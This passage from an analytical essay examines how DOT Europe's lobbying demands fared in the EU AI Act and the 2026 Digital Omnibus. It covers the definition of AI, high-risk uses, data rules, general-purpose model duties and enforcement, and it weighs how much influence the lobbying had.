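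An AI system's usefulness is weak evidence that it is low-risk. Diagnostic software may save lives but still need careful testing, because a doctor who relies on it will tend to miss the tumours it misses. El Ramly also warned against "designating all AI systems as high-risk", which neither institution was proposing. Her point about adding areas to Annex III was better, since each new area could bring in harmless uses along with harmful ones.

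By autumn 2023, the law was in trilogue, the negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text. Much of the dispute now concerned general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can serve many purposes and become part of other companies' products. DOT Europe's *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023), dated 23 October, contained three requests that built on the 2021 paper:

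- **Profiling.** Negotiators were discussing an exemption for minor uses in Annex III that would not apply to profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's work, finances, interests or behaviour. DOT Europe wanted profiling to count as high-risk only if it had "significant legal effects".
- **General-purpose AI.** It opposed a system of tiers with heavier duties for some models, and argued that criteria like those for very large online platforms do not capture the risk from a system's outputs.
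- **Liability.** It regretted that negotiators were dividing duties along the value chain without considering "limited liability".

The profiling test was narrower than the one in EU data protection law, which also covers effects "similarly significant" to legal ones. For example, a company that turns down a job applicant may not change the applicant's legal position, but the loss can still be serious. The letter did not explain "limited liability". In EU internet law, the phrase usually refers to hosting companies' protection from liability for their users' content, so the association may have wanted something similar for AI suppliers.

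In a statement dated 7 December, DOT Europe (2023) responded to a deal that negotiators had "just announced" and complained of a "significant departure" from the risk-based approach. A session of about 22 hours had ended without a deal on 7 December, and the negotiators reached one late the next day. DOT Europe must have misdated the statement or written it in advance. El Ramly's criticism repeated, almost word for word, the October letter's passage on tiers for general-purpose AI, and these tiers were probably her main objection.

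She was partly right. The co-legislators kept the risk levels for different uses but added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. In *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, Tristan Marcelin explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks but these models "according to their capabilities".

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later amended it. The European Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no company has had to comply with the high-risk requirements.

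### The definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the final Act replaced the 2021 proposal's list of techniques with a definition of an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. DOT Europe wanted an exclusion for statistical and linear programming systems, but neither passage contains one.

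The association got closer to its goal in February 2025, when the European Commission first published the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The Commission excluded simple prediction systems from the definition, such as a shop's sales forecast that only averages past sales. It also excluded software that charts sales without recommending anything, and systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

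That last exclusion could affect the loan scorer described earlier, which uses logistic regression. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, noted that lenders often use regression to assess credit risk, so the exclusion could have a large effect. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Act's definition does cover logistic regression.

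The ICCL seems to be right. Setting the loan scorer's weights from past borrowers' records is supervised learning, which the European Commission treats as an AI technique elsewhere in the same guidelines. The Commission justified the exclusion by saying that regression does not go beyond "basic data processing", which it defined as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling". Fitting the loan formula involves both learning and modelling. A court could also read the exclusion as covering only software that makes regression run faster.

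It is also unclear whether the Act covers linear programming, which neither the Act nor the guidelines mention by name. The Commission included "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a program AI, then excluded a chess program that searches for moves by fixed rules. The delivery planner from the earlier example also follows a fixed procedure, so it is probably outside the Act too. But in 2026, the European Parliament and Council created a category for assessors of "AI systems based on search and optimisation", so they evidently expected the Act to cover some of these programs.

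DOT Europe's demand was partly met. The co-legislators narrowed the definition of AI, and the Commission's guidelines excluded some statistical software from it. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could later rule that a lender's credit formula was already high-risk AI when the lender relied on them to treat it as excluded.

### High-risk uses

The co-legislators kept the list in Annex III but exempted systems that pose no significant risk of harm, a smaller change than DOT Europe had asked for. Under Article 6(3), a provider can use this exemption if its system is intended to do one of four things:

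1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed
3. detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
4. prepare for an assessment that falls within one of the listed uses.

A program that only removes duplicate job applications should now be exempt, because a recital lists detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. Its provider must still document why the exemption applies and register the program in an EU database.

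The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by their predicted performance is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. DOT Europe lost on this point, but profiling did not become a new high-risk area, which it had feared in 2023. The profiling rule matters only for uses already in Annex III, so a music service that profiles its listeners to recommend songs is not high-risk.

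The co-legislators both narrowed and extended the list of high-risk uses. Allocating tasks to workers is now high-risk only if the system does so based on their behaviour or personal traits, so a program that assigns delivery rounds purely by distance is no longer covered. The co-legislators added life and health insurance pricing and AI intended to influence how people vote. Parliament had also wanted to include the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms. In its 2023 letter, DOT Europe objected that the Digital Services Act already regulated them, and the final list does not include them.

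Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, general software would be high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those uses as part of the software's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the supplier's examples or advertising promoted them.

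A general chatbot could become high-risk in this way even though nobody designed it for hiring or credit scoring. This is far from what DOT Europe wanted. It also stretches the Act, which defines a system's purpose by what the provider specifies, because a provider that doesn't mention hiring has not obviously decided to offer a hiring tool. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December.

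DOT Europe largely got the procedure it wanted for amending the high-risk category, but only part of the narrowing it sought. The Commission can now remove uses from Annex III as well as add them, provided that a removed use no longer poses significant risks and overall protection does not fall. It must also review the list every year.

### Training data

DOT Europe's clearest success was on data quality. Data now have to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", rather than absolutely, and only "sufficiently" representative. The co-legislators also halved the maximum fine for breaking the data rules, to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They did not change the wording of Article 10(3) in 2026.

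With the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council did extend a related rule, which permits processing sensitive information for bias checks, to deployers (called "users" in the proposal) and to AI that is not high-risk. A social network could use such data, where strictly necessary, to check whether its moderation software wrongly removes more posts by members of one ethnic group. In 2023, DOT Europe had warned that overly broad bans might prevent work such as bias correction in content moderation.

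Companies still do not know how much checking is enough. The third review of job applications in the earlier example was possible but wasteful, and the phrase "best extent possible" does not mention cost. European standards bodies were supposed to provide technical detail by April 2025 but missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

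### The value chain and general-purpose AI

The final Act settles several questions that the 2021 proposal had left open. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a general system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. In the earlier example, the firm that built a CV-screening tool on a cloud company's language model would therefore have a legal basis for asking how the model works.

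In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added detail on what happens when one company takes over from another as provider. The original provider must share its documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. Companies that break these rules, or the rule on written agreements, can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

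The outcome for the employer that sends CVs straight to the general text service now depends on how the cloud company describes that service. If the cloud company advertised it for all kinds of work without ruling out hiring, the service would already be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, and the cloud company would be the provider and the employer only a deployer. If the cloud company consistently ruled out hiring, the employer would become the provider, and the takeover rule would not entitle it to demand the documentation.

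Most suppliers would presumably prefer to rule out use in hiring. It is reasonable to hold an employer responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but the employer would then have to assess a model that it did not build and may not understand. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may ease this problem.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. DOT Europe had called disclosure obligations "impossible to meet" because companies collect so much material from the web. The required summary is less demanding than a full list.

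The most capable models carry further duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the line. With 120 billion parameters it would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and cross it, although the two models might be equally risky in practice. The developer can challenge the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

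This supports DOT Europe's complaint that such criteria are only proxies for risk. But the association's preferred alternative, regulating each use separately, works poorly for flaws that only the model's developer can fix. The co-legislators had good reason to reject its request to avoid tiers, although their threshold is crude.

They did not connect these duties to liability either. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's failure to meet its duties had led to the harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

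AI companies thus avoided rules that would have made it easier to sue them, but they still face different national laws on fault. A revised Product Liability Directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product or component. A rejected job applicant whose only loss was a potential salary would have to rely on other laws.

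The co-legislators partly met DOT Europe's request for clearer supply-chain duties, but in doing so they gave its members that sell general-purpose models more work than the 2021 proposal would have.

### Enforcement

The omnibus moves a large share of supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council made the office solely responsible for two groups of AI systems:

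- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems from banks and police forces
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, meaning one that the Commission has designated because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

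This comes close to the single supervisor that large internet companies might have wanted in 2021. Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and TikTok, all members at the time, run services in the second group. Smaller companies gain much less. A cloud company that builds a hiring tool on its own language model will deal with the AI Office, but a small software firm that builds the same tool on the cloud company's model could still face authorities in 27 countries.

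A single supervisor can still be strict. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose fines. It can also make a company that has broken the rules pay the full cost of the investigation, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but does not set staff numbers.

The final Act also lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, which the 2021 proposal did not. If the complaint concerns a system that the AI Office supervises, the national authority can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. People can therefore complain in their own country even if the AI Office investigates.

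Companies may also receive fewer separate requests for documents, because equality bodies and similar organisations must now ask the market surveillance authority, not the company, for the company's AI Act documentation. These organisations keep any powers they have under other laws. DOT Europe's demand for simpler enforcement was partly met, mostly to the benefit of its largest members.

### Why a match does not prove influence

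Several of DOT Europe's demands became law, at least in part, but it was rarely alone in making them:

| Demand in 2021 | Outcome | Others who wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude purely statistical and linear programming systems | Partly met | BusinessEurope, DIGITALEUROPE, Ebers and colleagues, the Council |
| Limit the high-risk category | Partly met | BusinessEurope, the Council |
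| Set out how the category can change | Largely met | Ebers and colleagues |
| Relax the training data requirements | Met | Signatories of the October 2021 joint letter, the Council |
| Clarify duties along the supply chain | Partly met | Signatories of the joint letter, Portugal |
| Simplify enforcement | Partly met | Signatories of the joint letter; AlgorithmWatch wanted clearer roles |

The Council is the most important name in the table because it had a vote. The member states' negotiating position of December 2022 narrowed the definition of AI, exempted listed systems whose output played a "purely accessory" role in a decision, and added the words "to the best extent possible" to the data rule. The member states may have listened to DOT Europe, another association, companies in their own countries or their own officials. The final definition also follows, nearly word for word, one adopted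 in November 2023 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

The delay in 2026 had many supporters too. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) described the need for a delay as "widely acknowledged", since standards, guidance and some national authorities were not ready. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, called the delay a long-standing demand of European start-ups. The co-legislators also cited the missing standards and authorities as reasons for it.

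DOT Europe and 14 other associations signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 10 April. They supported fixed dates for the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council had already backed them, so the statement cannot have caused that success. The associations did worse on questions that were still open. They asked for 12 months' grace on marking AI-generated content, including for new systems, but got four months, and only for systems already on the market. They wanted to remove the registration duty for systems that use the high-risk exemption, but the co-legislators kept the duty and shortened the form. They also proposed leaving AI in a whole group of regulated products mainly to sector laws, but the co-legislators agreed to this only for machinery.

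A provision that adopted wording or a solution only DOT Europe had proposed would be better evidence of its influence. Its most specific requests, the exclusion for linear programming and the "significant legal effects" test for profiling, do not appear in the Act. This suggests that the association had limited influence of its own, though it may have strengthened demands that others shared or helped keep social media recommendations out of Annex III. Its larger members also lobbied separately, which makes its contribution even harder to isolate.
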